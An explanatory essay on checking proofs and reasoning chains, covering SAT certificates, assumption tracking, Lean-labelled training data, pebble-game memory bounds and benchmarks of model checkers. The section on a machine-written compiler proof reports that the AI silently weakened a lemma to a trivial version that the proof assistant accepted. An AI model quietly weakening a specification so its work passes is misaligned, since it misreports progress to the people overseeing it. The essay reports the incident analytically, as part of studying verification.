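To check step 5, suppose b is false. Clause 1 then forces a to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so b must be true. At step 6, clause 5 makes b true and clause 3 then forces a to be true, which makes clause 4 false. An LRAT checker follows the listed clauses in order, but a DRAT checker has to find them by working out everything that the current clauses force, which is slow when there are millions of clauses. Certificates can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a computer proof of a colouring problem about Pythagorean triples,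 and its full certificate took up about 200 terabytes.

Many solvers write DRAT because it is easier to produce. A separate program can then search once for the clauses each step needs and produce an LRAT version. This is premise extraction, as in the work of Mukherjee and colleagues, but here a bad extraction cannot make an invalid step pass. The LRAT checker confirms that every listed clause is in the current set and that the list leads to a contradiction, so the check fails if the extractor omits a needed clause or names one that the solver has deleted. A premise-only checker of prose has no record of which assumptions are still in force, so it cannot detect an expired one.

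### Steps that depend on the whole set

Both formats also allow a kind of step that has no short list of premises. RAT, short for "resolution asymmetric tautology", lets a solver add a clause that doesn't follow from the current set, provided that the addition can't make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable. Let F be the current set, C the new clause and ℓ one of its literals. The condition is that, for every clause D in F that contains ¬ℓ, the combined clause

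C ∪ (D \ {¬ℓ})

passes the test used for step 5 above.

The simplest case is a new clause made up of a single literal, x. If no clause in F contains ¬x, the step is valid without any test, because nothing prevents the solver from setting x to true. But if F contains the clause ¬x, perhaps from ten million lines earlier, the same step would turn a satisfiable set into a contradictory one. So the step's validity depends on what is absent from F, and no selection of clauses can show that F contains no others.

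Unlike an ordinary inference, a RAT step can become invalid when the set gains a clause, and valid when the set loses one. LRAT handles RAT steps by listing every clause that contains ¬ℓ, with a short derivation for each. The checker must still go through the whole current set to confirm that the list is complete.

Mathematicians take similar steps in prose when they write "without loss of generality" or "call it a". In the earlier example about two numbers with an odd sum, naming the even one a was valid only if nothing before that point had restricted a. A premise extractor looks for lines that support a step, so it can miss a line that makes the step invalid. A program with the full list of names in use would detect the conflict immediately.

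### Labelling results with their assumptions

In 1986, Johan de Kleer proposed another way to keep track of the context, the assumption-based truth maintenance system. It keeps every result, even after an assumption ends, and labels it with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. In the running example, x² ≤ 3x would have the label {x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0}. In the case x < 0, the program checks whether the assumptions in force, x ≤ 3 and x < 0, include everything in the label. Because x ≥ 0 is missing, the result is unavailable there. The system also records combinations of assumptions that contradict each other, such as x ≥ 0 and x < 0.

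De Kleer designed this for problem-solving programs that explore many alternatives side by side. It suits them because they can switch between alternatives by changing the set of assumptions in force, without deriving anything again. However, the labels can require a lot of computation and memory. Twenty assumptions have more than a million subsets, and a result that follows in many ways may need a long label.

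*Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2026) describes a reasoning engine that organises assumptions in a related way. Each premise of a conjecture has its own block of memory, and each block can read what the blocks above it have derived. The engine also records where every derived statement came from. Given the necessary lemmas as conjectures, it proved that whole numbers above 1 factor uniquely into primes, and Lean accepted the proof.

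### Translating prose into logic

Unlike the methods above, which start from formal text, *VeriCoT* starts from a model's prose. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and the solver Z3 tests whether the formula follows from everything established so far. If it does not, the model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. If this fails, the system reports the step as contradictory, ungrounded or untranslatable.

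One example asks whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" passes once the model adds the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. According to the paper, the system would report "at most 15" as a contradiction. But the rule sets only an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with an age of 15, so the step would be ungrounded rather than contradictory. Someone born in 2005 turns 18 in 2023, which also implies a lower limit on Charlie's age, but the translation leaves that limit out.

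The next table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator.

| Problems | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Most chains fail, and on biomedical questions a pass hardly changes the odds that the answer is right. Without the search for premises, at most 3.3 percent of chains passed on any of the three sets, so nearly all chains depend on unstated premises. Feeding the errors back to the model raised pass rates by 8 to 15 points but changed the accuracy of the answers by less than 2 points, so the model mostly became better at writing chains that pass.

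VeriCoT only adds to its set of established statements, so as the algorithm is written, a temporary assumption such as "suppose x ≥ 0" stays in the set permanently. In the faulty proof by cases, the system would then report "suppose instead that x < 0" as a contradiction and leave it out. Step 9, x² ≤ 3x, would pass because step 5 had already established it. The system would reject the proof, but because of a legitimate step, and it would accept the faulty step. It would reject a correct proof by cases in the same way. A translator could avoid this by writing each supposition as a condition ("if x ≥ 0, then x² ≤ 3x"), but it would have to identify where each supposition ends.

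### Training a prose checker with labels from Lean

*LeanPRM* uses the mechanical checker only to produce training data. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered sentences, each paired with Lean code meant to carry out the same step. The model doesn't see Lean's output, because it would then repair its mistakes, which the researchers want to keep. Lean checks the steps in order. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the rest incorrect. A second model reads Lean's error message, tries once to repair failures that are only about syntax, and sorts the other failures into classes. This produces 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect, with 152,005 steps labelled without human annotation.

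The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the prose and the labels. After training, it labelled every step correctly in 74.7 percent of 200 proofs kept out of training, up from 48.2 percent. The same model trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues reached 60.3 percent, and four commercial models reached between 71.7 and 80.3 percent. The 200 proofs come from the same pipeline as the training data, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the pipeline's conventions. On outside tests, the model trained on Lean labels did better than the one trained on human labels in three of four comparisons, but it scored lower on ProcessBench, with 74.9 against 83.0.

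The checker has no access to Lean after training. It reads prose and has to keep track of the context by itself, so Lean's exact record helps it only by providing better training examples.

The largest class of errors is the "unjustified assumption", a claim that the preceding steps do not support. These labels are noisy. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 steps with this label correct and justified. According to the paper, most of these were sound steps whose Lean code had failed for a formal reason that the second model misclassified as mathematical. With only 30 steps, the true share of sound steps could plausibly be about 27 to 61 percent, and the judge may have been too lenient. The labels were much less reliable in four other classes, which describe failures of the formal code. In each, 23 to 28 of 30 steps were judged sound, and the researchers removed these classes from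 the data.

The code can fail to match the prose, as in one published example where Lean labels a true proof step "incorrect". The theorem is about 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. There are nine such primes, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 of the proof is the claim that one can remove at least (n − 512)/2 such pairs from any n of these numbers. This is true because two numbers must share a pattern as long as more than 512 remain.

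Step 6 then counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. This is a mistake because different pairs can have the same root (1 × 36 and 4 × 9 are both 6²). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, which the benchmark counts as wrong. The Lean code for step 5 seems to count by roots already, so Lean rejected step 5 for an error that appears in the prose only at step 6. For the prose, the two commercial models arguably gave the better answer.

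Lean does have an advantage with proofs that stop too early, because the goal stays open. One proof in the benchmark ends at its nineteenth step with "Let S denote the sum of all the aᵢ", without reaching its conclusion. All four commercial models accepted every step. The label for the gap falls on the definition of S, which is harmless, but the verdict on the whole proof is correct.

### A weakened lemma in a compiler proof

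*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes what a proof assistant catches and misses in a long project. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, took roughly 96 hours to write a proof of about 7,800 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. The proof shows that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. It followed the plan of a related 5,300-line proof that human experts had written over several months.

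The model often left gaps to fill in later, using a placeholder that Rocq provisionally accepts as a proof. The last two gaps in the main argument rested on the false assumption that certain variables in the translated program could never coincide. Rocq did not reject the claims earlier because, like NDL, it checks each step relative to what is in force, and a placeholder puts an unproved claim in force. The error became apparent when the model had to prove the claims, and the model repaired the proof by treating the case of equal variables separately.

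A second incident involved programs that never finish. The model had to prove that if the original program is still running after f steps, the translated one is still running after some number of steps g, with g ≥ f. This can fail because the translation is sometimes faster. For example, one expression takes three steps before translation and two after it. The model found a counterexample, but at one point it also silently deleted the condition g ≥ f and chose g = 0. Rocq accepted the new lemma, which was true but useless because every program is still running after zero steps.

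The change was noticed during the proof of the top-level theorem. A weakened lemma is likely to cause trouble eventually, because Rocq will reject later steps that need the stronger version. Nothing in the proof depends on the final theorem, so someone has to read it to check that it hasn't been weakened. The published theorem covers only programs that finish, as the paper states.

The model kept track of the proof much less reliably than Rocq did. Whenever a session outgrew the context window, the software compressed the earlier conversation, and the model sometimes had to reread the files to find out where the proof stood. This wasted time, but if the model forgot that a step needed an assumption, Rocq still would not accept the step without it.

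### Proving the intended statement

A mechanical checker tests a proof against the definitions and theorem it receives, which may differ from the ones the writer had in mind. For example, the claim that x² ≤ 9 whenever x ≤ 3 is false for real numbers, but it becomes true if a translator declares x to be a natural number, because x can then only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The case x < 0 is then impossible, and since anything follows from an impossible assumption, even step 9 has a valid proof. Lean would accept the whole argument, even though the declaration of x at the top is wrong.

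This kind of check now matters on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 shows what such a comparison involves. The exponent measures how fast the number of operations must grow with the size of the matrices. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) read the formal statement, which defines programs that may add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the outputs to equal the matrix product exactly. The exponent is the lowest growth rate that such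 programs can approach, and the theorem states that it equals 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic).

The theorem in the 111-page paper is broader because it also allows division, which the formal definition leaves out. Maier expects this to make little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change it over infinite fields. The paper also proves that for every n of at least 2, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. The Lean proof doesn't cover this bound, though a reader who knows only that "the result is formalized" could easily assume that it does.

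Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a rebuild of the 257,771-line Lean proof. Two separately written checkers accepted the proof, which has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The paper relies on companion manuscripts at one point, but the Lean proof includes the necessary argument, so it also depends less on outside context. Anyone who trusts the checkers only has to read the statement and its definitions, which Maier describes as short.

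Definitions can still be tricky to read. One part of the paper shows that any network of a certain kind must be large if it can tell whether a list contains repeated entries. The extension to ordinary circuits of logic gates was only in prose until Go Check Yourself formalized it. If no circuit satisfied the formal definition, a theorem saying "every circuit that does this is large" would be vacuously true, and Lean would still accept it. The audit therefore includes a construction of a working circuit for every word length from 1 upwards. No circuit satisfies the definition at length 0, but this is harmless because the theorem is about long words.

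## How much of an argument a checker has to remember

Lean can keep track of every definition and assumption in a proof of 257,771 lines. A person can't, and a language model has a limited context window. For a person or a model, checking an argument in small pieces takes little work only if each piece depends on little of the rest. How much the checker has to remember depends on the structure of the argument and on whether the checker can go back and reread.

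A directed graph without cycles can represent an argument's structure, with a node for each step and an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes a proof that is written as a sequence of lines but has a two-dimensional graph. Because a program translated the proof from a theorem prover's output, it also argues by contradiction where a direct argument would do, so a reader has to remember an extra assumption.

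### Reading once and looking back

A one-pass checker reads the text from start to finish without going back, so it has to store every result that a later step will use. Someone at a lecture similarly has to remember earlier results once the lecturer has wiped the board.

A look-back checker can return to any line. If every step names its premises, it needs only the current step, its premises and pointers to where they are. In an argument of a million steps, a pointer takes 20 bits, whether the premise is one line back or 900,000. LRAT certificates contain such pointers, and Barkallah and colleagues rely on similar links to prove their bound on the context of a module. Without pointers, the checker has to search for the premises. Step 400 has 399 earlier steps, which form 79,401 possible pairs of premises.

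A person checking a printed proof can look back at earlier steps, though this takes time. A language model can look back too, because attention gives it access to what it stored for each earlier word in its context window. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B does this in short stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink. When the model reads the name of a drink, it stores an address there that records which character and container go with that drink. When it reaches a question, it forms a pointer that matches the address, and attention follows the pointer back to the drink.

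To test this, the researchers copied internal activity from a second story, with different drinks, into the model's processing of the first. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from coffee to beer, the other drink in the first story. The second story contained no beer, so the copied activity must have encoded a position rather than a word.

This is good evidence that models can look back, but it comes only from stories of a few sentences, and the researchers used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. A proof may be harder because the model stores the address before it has seen the later steps. A person can reread a definition with the new step in mind. A model can do something similar by writing the definition out again, but otherwise it relies on what it stored the first time. Once the text no longer fits in the context window, a model without access to the original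 has only the summary it kept, which makes it closer to a one-pass checker.

### Pebbles as memory

Computer scientists use the pebble game to measure how much a one-pass checker must hold. Nordström (2015), in *New Wine into Old Wineskins*, surveys the main results. A pebble on a step means that its result is in memory, and the rules are:

- The player may place a pebble on a step without premises at any time.
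- The player may place a pebble on any other step if all its premises have pebbles.
- The player may remove a pebble at any time.

The goal is to put a pebble on the conclusion. The number of pebbles a graph needs is the smallest limit on how many can be on the graph at once that still lets the player reach this goal.

Take the three facts x = 2, y = 3 and z = 5. The first two give the lemma x + y = 5, the last two give the lemma y + z = 8, and the lemmas together give the conclusion (x + y)(y + z) = 40. Here is the game played on a blackboard:

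| Move | On the board afterwards | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Write x = 2 | x = 2 | 1 |
| Write y = 3 | x = 2, y = 3 | 2 |
| Write x + y = 5 | x = 2, y = 3, x + y = 5 | 3 |
| Erase x = 2 | y = 3, x + y = 5 | 2 |
| Write z = 5 | y = 3, x + y = 5, z = 5 | 3 |
| Write y + z = 8 | y = 3, x + y = 5, z = 5, y + z = 8 | 4 |
| Erase y = 3 and z = 5 | x + y = 5, y + z = 8 | 2 |
| Write the conclusion | x + y = 5, y + z = 8, (x + y)(y + z) = 40 | 3 |

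No other order works with only three statements on the board. The player needs both lemmas there to write the conclusion, so the earlier lemma must still be on the board when the player writes the later one. The later lemma's two premises must be there too, which makes four statements including the later lemma itself.

A graph of this shape is called a pyramid. A pyramid with h + 1 facts in the bottom row and one fewer step in each row above needs exactly h + 2 pebbles. With 101 facts in the bottom row, it has 5,151 steps in total and needs 102 pebbles. Some versions of the game let the player slide a pebble from a premise to the new result, which is like writing the result over the premise. This always saves exactly one pebble, so the six-step example would need three.

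Writers sometimes use a lemma before they prove it. The game can represent this with white pebbles, which the player may place anywhere but may remove only when all the premises of that step have pebbles. The game finishes with one ordinary pebble on the conclusion and no others on the graph. *Towards an Optimal Separation of Space and Length in Resolution* (2008) interprets a finished game as a proof in which all assumptions made along the way have been eliminated. White pebbles roughly halve the number of pebbles a large pyramid needs, from 102 to about 50 in the example above. Postponing proofs can therefore reduce how much a reader has to remember, as long as the reader keeps track of which claims are still unproved.

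### Pebble counts for real proofs

In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) counted pebbles for 47,248 proofs from the set theory library of the proof assistant Metamath. In their version of the game, a premise disappears as soon as no later step needs it. The median proof has 15 statements, and the median peak is 5 statements in memory at once. In one proof, the first line introduces a fact that no step uses until line 48. Reordering moved that fact to line 47 and cut the peak from 9 statements to 6.

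Reordering a proof to save memory can move premises further from the steps that use them. In another proof, reordering cut the peak number of statements held in memory from 5 to 4 but raised the average distance from a step to its premises from 2.6 lines to 2.7. A distant premise has to be held for longer, but it still takes up only one place in memory.

These counts probably understate what a reader of prose has to remember. They leave out the library theorems that the steps apply, though a reader can look those up by name. The game also depends on somebody knowing when a result won't be needed again. Lindsay and colleagues compare it to a lecture in which the presenter, not the audience, decides what to erase. A one-pass checker of an ordinary argument has no such guidance, so it has to keep everything or guess what it can forget.

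### The worst case, and the cost of forgetting

The number of pebbles needed can grow almost as fast as the argument. In *On Time Versus Space* (1977, result first presented in 1975), Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that a graph of n steps needs at most order n/log n pebbles if the number of premises per step is bounded. *Space Bounds for a Game on Graphs* (1976) showed that this general bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. For a million steps, n/log n is about 50,000 with base-2 logarithms.

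Shallow arguments need far fewer pebbles. If the longest path from a fact to the conclusion has d arrows, and no step has more than ℓ premises, then dℓ + 1 pebbles are enough. With d = 10 and ℓ = 2, an argument can have up to 2,047 steps but needs at most 21 pebbles. The strategy behind this bound derives a lemma again from the facts each time the argument uses it.

Forgetting lemmas and re-deriving them can add a great deal of work. According to Nordström, the saving that Hopcroft and colleagues found increases the number of moves exponentially, and for some graphs no strategy avoids this. *Time-space trade-offs in a pebble game* describes graphs that take n moves with c₁√n pebbles, but need at least 2^(c₃√n) moves with a smaller multiple of √n pebbles. If c₃ were 1, a graph of 10,000 steps would take more than 10³⁰ moves with the smaller number of pebbles. Writing the lemmas down and looking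 back at them would be much easier.

Rewriting a proof into modules can't always reduce the memory needed to check it, because sometimes every proof of the theorem in a given system needs a lot. *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (Nordström, 2013) covers resolution, a proof system with a single rule that combines two clauses into a new one. The survey defines the space of a proof as the largest number of clauses held in memory at once. Some sets of clauses have a resolution proof of length L, yet every resolution proof of the same result needs space of order L/log L. A richer proof system might avoid the problem.

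Each pebble stands for a whole result that is either present or absent, but a computer can also store information less directly. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that memory of order √(t log t) is enough to simulate t steps of a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. Ignoring constants, a million steps need roughly 4,500 units of memory under this bound, compared with 50,000 under the older bound of t/log t. The simulation may recompute the same block of steps many times. Nobody would check a proof this way, but the result means that a lower bound on pebbles is not automatically a lower bound on memory.

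### Restating everything on every line

A checker can have the state of an argument written out again at each step instead of remembering it. The proof of the Cook–Levin theorem uses this idea to show that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof represents a run of a Turing machine as a table called a tableau. Each row records the machine's complete configuration, which is the symbols on its tape, the position of its reading head and its internal state. In an MIT lecture, the tableau for a machine that runs for nᵏ steps has nᵏ rows and nᵏ columns.

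A step of the machine changes only the cells around the head, so a checker can go through the tableau in windows two rows high and three columns wide. In an example from a University of Toronto handout, a window with `a b c` in its upper row and `a c c` in its lower row is never legal, because the head isn't there to change the `b`. According to University of Illinois Chicago's *Lecture 5* (2025), if the first row is right and every window is legal, the transitions are right too. The checker can find a symbol in the row above even if the machine wrote it a million steps earlier.

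Writing out the memory at every step makes an argument longer. A run of t steps with s cells of memory takes t × s cells to write out. The blackboard table above is a small tableau, and its eight rows contain 20 statements, while the original argument had six. Dropping finished results saves a lot of this length. A 400-step argument would take 3,600 statements if every line held nine, but 80,200 if each line repeated everything so far.

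Metamath proofs seem to grow only modestly when every line restates all the statements in memory. Lindsay and colleagues calculate the restated length by adding up the number of statements in memory after each step. The median total is 38, about two and a half times the median proof length.

In the faulty proof by cases, step 9 with its assumptions restated would read "given x ≤ 3 and x < 0, x² ≤ 3x", and a checker could reject it without seeing any other line. If the writer had wrongly restated the second assumption as x ≥ 0, the checker could catch the error by comparing it with the previous line, which has x < 0.

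Language models can work in a similar way. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation that fits in memory s if its context window has length of order s. The model repeatedly rewrites the current state in the window, so t steps require writing order t × s tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens per step from order s to order sᶜ, where c can be made arbitrarily small if the model has enough attention heads and layers. With s = 1,000 and c = 0.1, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 2, ignoring constant factors. Both theorems show that suitable transformers exist, but neither is evidence that training produces them.

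A checker does not always need to copy the whole state. Some cryptographic proof systems list every access to a computer's memory twice, once in order of time and once in order of address. In the second list, each read follows the earlier entries for the same address, so a checker can compare neighbouring entries. A mathematician could similarly list every use of a lemma under its statement. In the 2024 Olympiad proof, this would have put the early lemma next to its misuse.

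### Context that nobody has listed

If a writer has a complete list of what each step depends on, they can always remove a distant dependency by making the text longer or repeating work. For a Turing machine, the list is complete by definition because nothing outside the configuration can affect the next step. No definition guarantees this for ordinary prose, where a step may depend on a convention about logarithms, on what "safe" meant in an earlier paragraph, or on the fact that nobody has yet restricted a variable.

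*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts dependency graphs from the text that models write while solving puzzles. Its method starts from the set of all possible elementary claims about a puzzle. A research paper or a legal argument has no comparable set. The method also merges certain restated claims with their first occurrence. In the faulty proof by cases, such merging could treat steps 5 and 9 as the same claim, although they rest on different assumptions.

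Restating the state also cannot reveal anything the writer left out of it. If every line of that proof omitted the sign of x, each line would agree with its neighbours and the error at step 9 would stay hidden.

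## Whether model checkers get worse as chains grow longer

A longer chain gives a checker more chances to make a mistake, so its verdict on the whole chain becomes less reliable even if it judges each step as well as before. Some researchers also claim that models judge a step less accurately when more text surrounds it. Only the second effect would suggest that models lose track of distant context, but many published scores mix the two.

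### What constant accuracy predicts

If a checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of valid steps, independently of one another, and accepts a chain only when every step passes, a correct chain of n steps passes with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 0.82 for 20 steps and 0.37 for 100. To pass 82 percent of correct 100-step chains, the checker would have to wrongly reject only 0.2 percent of valid steps.

On flawed chains, the same checker seems to improve with length. Suppose a chain has one faulty step, which the checker catches with probability 0.6. It rejects the chain if it catches the fault or raises a false alarm anywhere else, so the probability of rejection rises from 0.67 at 20 steps to 0.85 at 100. Many of the extra rejections are for the wrong reason. If the checker must also name the first error, and the fault lies halfway through, its success rate falls from 0.55 to 0.37 over the same lengths.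 A benchmark can therefore show improvement or decline depending on its mix of chains and its scoring rule.

False alarms are not independent, because one misjudged early step can set off a run of wrong flags, as Chen and colleagues found. If false alarms always came in runs of five, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean one run per 500 steps, and a correct 100-step chain would pass with probability 0.82, compared with 0.37 if false alarms were independent.

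Data in *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggest that clustering is strong. A panel of four models checked 1,920 solutions to competition problems, all written by one model, with about 154 steps each. In solutions with the right final answer, the panel reported an average of 0.99 defects. Leaving aside a few findings that the panel rated harmless, 67 percent of these solutions had no defects, compared with about 37 percent expected if defects had fallen at random. Some of the reported defects are probably real, since a right answer can come from flawed reasoning. Even so, the formula 0.99ⁿ probably exaggerates how fast pass rates fall.

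### DeltaBench

Much of the evidence that per-step accuracy falls as chains grow longer comes from DeltaBench, a benchmark introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,236 chains were produced by three reasoning models and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They average 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has 13,246. GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and people with graduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors.

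He and colleagues asked critic models to list every faulty section. PRMs gave each section a score, and the researchers counted a section as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the dataset average. The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8 percent, and the best PRM had 29.2 percent. The critics' F1 scores were markedly lower on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000, while the PRMs' F1 scores changed less.

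He and colleagues attribute the difference to PRMs evaluating sections one after another instead of processing the whole output at once. But a PRM normally reads everything before the section it is scoring, so near the end of a chain its input is almost as long as the critic's. The form of the answer may matter more, since a PRM must score every section, whereas a critic can stop after naming a few. A critic that always names two sections can find every error in a chain with two errors, but only half in a chain with four. The PRMs' scores also had less room to fall, since four of the six scored about 12 percent or less overall.

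Nobody controlled the length of these chains. Models tend to write more on harder problems, and a critic that can't solve a problem will probably judge its solution poorly at any length. Longer chains may also contain different kinds of error. Most models in the study were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had F1 scores of 36 percent and 23 percent respectively. If long chains contain more abandoned or misguided strategies, that alone will lower scores.

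F1 also depends on how many of the sections are faulty. Consider a checker that always catches 60 percent of faulty sections and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Over many chains of the same kind, its F1 would be as follows:

| Sections in chain | Faulty sections | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.52 |

The checker judges sections equally well in all three rows, but its F1 halves when the chain grows and the number of errors stays the same. He et al. compare F1 across chain lengths without adjusting for the share of faulty sections.

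According to Wang and colleagues, DeltaBench's scoring program treats sections marked "unuseful" as errors, so a critic loses points if it doesn't flag a harmless digression. The program also ignores flags after the last annotated section, which can hide false alarms late in a chain. The first problem lowers scores and the second can raise them, and it's hard to guess which matters more for long chains.

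### DeltaBench with 2026 models

Wang and colleagues ran newer models on DeltaBench. Under the original scoring, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4, compared with 40.8 for the best critic in the original study. Wang and colleagues think their prompt accounts for part of the gain. They did not break the scores down by length, so the results do not show whether newer models still do worse on longer chains.

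The one sign of trouble with length was that Opus 4.6 returned empty responses on 10 of the longest chains, even after several retries and with a 24,000-token output limit. Those chains were mostly on the hardest mathematics problems, so length and difficulty are again confounded. An empty response is also a different failure from a wrong judgement.

Wang and colleagues' figures also show that a checker can raise its original score by flagging more sections. They ran gpt-oss-120b three times and combined all its flags. The score rose to 48.2 percent, from 39.7 for the best single run, which put this much cheaper model slightly above GPT-5.4. But balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sections flagged and the share of sound sections passed, rose only from 60.5 to 61.7 percent. The combined list caught more errors mainly because it flagged more sections, both faulty and sound.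 Conversely, a checker that flagged too few sections in long chains would score lower without becoming worse at telling sound sections from faulty ones.

With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 percent on Hard2Verify, whose solutions average only 9.3 steps, and 61.8 percent on DeltaBench. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty steps and its accuracy on sound steps. The gap is consistent with a decline with length, but the two benchmarks also differ in subject matter, labelling and the size of the unit judged.

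### Long formal proofs

Formal proofs avoid some of these problems, because a program can determine exactly which steps are wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that includes three sets of proofs for models to check. Most steps cite the earlier results they use. A model has to say whether the proof is correct and, if it isn't, locate the first error.

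| Set | Proofs | Flawed proofs | Length | Temporary assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 300 | 150 | median 29 lines | some |
| Flat | 300 | 53 | median about 72 steps, longest 825 | few |
| Nested | 50 | 9 | 720 to 987 lines | about 216 per proof |

On the short set, the accuracy of the top ten models fell slightly as chains grew longer. The best of them stayed above 80 percent in every length band, up to about 50 lines. The weaker models declined somewhat more.

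The flat set is a better test of length. About 95 percent of its proofs have at most 150 steps, and a typical input, including the instructions, has about 7,000 tokens. Accuracy varied little with length among the top 12 models. In the DeltaBench tests by He and colleagues, critics declined over inputs of similar size. Token count alone is therefore unlikely to explain that decline, although the newer models may cope better with such inputs.

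The comparison by length leaves out 15 proofs, some with several hundred steps, that even the top models had difficulty with. These proofs also contain very large formulas, which would make them hard to check at any length. The longest of the remaining proofs come from problems about pyramid-shaped graphs and are among the easiest. Mistral's Magistral judged 40 percent of the pyramid proofs correctly but only 3 percent of the proofs based on a version of the pigeonhole principle.

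High scores on the flat set can be misleading, because always answering "correct" would score 82 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 84 percent overall but only 64 percent on the flawed proofs. It rejected 91 percent of the flawed proofs but often identified the wrong step as the error. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 98 percent and identified the right step in 91 percent.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why checkers blame the wrong step. A faulty step may look plausible until its consequences appear, so the first step a checker rejects can come after the real error. Some of the flaws deliberately introduced in ProofGrid negate a step's conclusion, which would make later steps that rely on the original conclusion look wrong too. In a longer chain, the consequences can appear further from the error, so checkers could get worse at locating errors as chains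 grow even if they do not get worse at detecting them.

The flat set mainly tests whether a model can look up a named line and judge a small inference. It contains few temporary assumptions. Its results are therefore reassuring about long texts with explicit references, but much less so about ordinary prose, where a writer may never mention the assumption that a step's validity depends on.

### Nested proofs of 800 lines

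The nested set uses temporary assumptions throughout, at an average depth of 5.3. Only four models were tested on it. In judging whether a proof was correct, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 66, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52 and GPT-5.4 scored 48. All four did worse than a checker that always answers "correct", which would again score 82 percent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence* takes this as a sign that the models do not reliably pick up the right structural cues.

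The low scores might come from length instead. GPT-5.4 judged 26 of the 50 proofs wrongly. Only nine of the proofs are flawed, so at least 17 of the 41 correct ones did not pass. The proofs average 839 lines, and one false alarm per 1,600 lines would be enough to cause that many failures.

The table roughly compares false-alarm rates on the flat and nested sets, using the published scores and assuming that false alarms are independent. It gives a range for the nested set because the scores do not show how many of the nine flawed proofs each model caught.

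| Model | False alarms per step, flat set | False alarms per line, nested set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.15% | 0.03–0.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.05% | 0.02–0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.03% | 0.05–0.10% |

Only Gemini seems to have raised false alarms at a higher rate on the nested proofs, and with 41 correct proofs even that could be partly chance. The two sets are only loosely comparable because a model has to decide whether a formula follows from several others in the flat set, whereas a line in the nested set usually applies one named rule, which should be easier to check. The rates still show that a model can fail on most long proofs while making very few mistakes per line.

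It is also unclear whether the models miss more errors in nested proofs, since those proofs contain only nine errors. Length and nesting increase together in this set, and there are no figures for accuracy by depth. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence* leaves the effects of nesting and "recall span" to future work. Recall span, which is how far back a cited result lies, matters most for distant dependencies.

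### Errors that models recognise in isolation

ProofGrid also tests whether models can write proofs. The researchers took failed proofs by nine leading models, selected one logically invalid step from each proof, and asked the model that had written it whether the step's conclusion followed from its premises. The models rejected all 928 steps, gave counterexamples, and mostly rated the questions as trivial or easy.

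In one proof, for example, GPT-5.2 derived A₁₅ from "A₁₆ or A₁₅". When asked about this inference on its own, it immediately pointed out that A₁₆ could be true and A₁₅ false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence* describes such models as knowing things locally but forgetting them globally.

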